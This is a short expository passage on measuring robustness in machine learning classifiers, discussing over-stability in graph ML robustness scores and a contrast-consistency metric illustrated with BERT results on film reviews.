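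A high robustness score may partly reflect over-stability. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined classifiers that label items in a network using their features and links. In one setting, 43% of the measured robustness came from predictions that stayed the same after the correct label had changed. Correcting for this could change the ranking of the models under weak attacks.

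Contrast sets allow a stricter measure, *contrast consistency*, which is the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and the edited text correctly. In Wang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, BERT scored 92.2% on the originals and 89.8% on the edited versions, but got both right in only 82.4% of pairs. A classifier that always returned "positive" would score zero. The measure doesn't test for over-sensitivity, but a developer could add a harmless paraphrase to each pair and require the model to label all three texts correctly.
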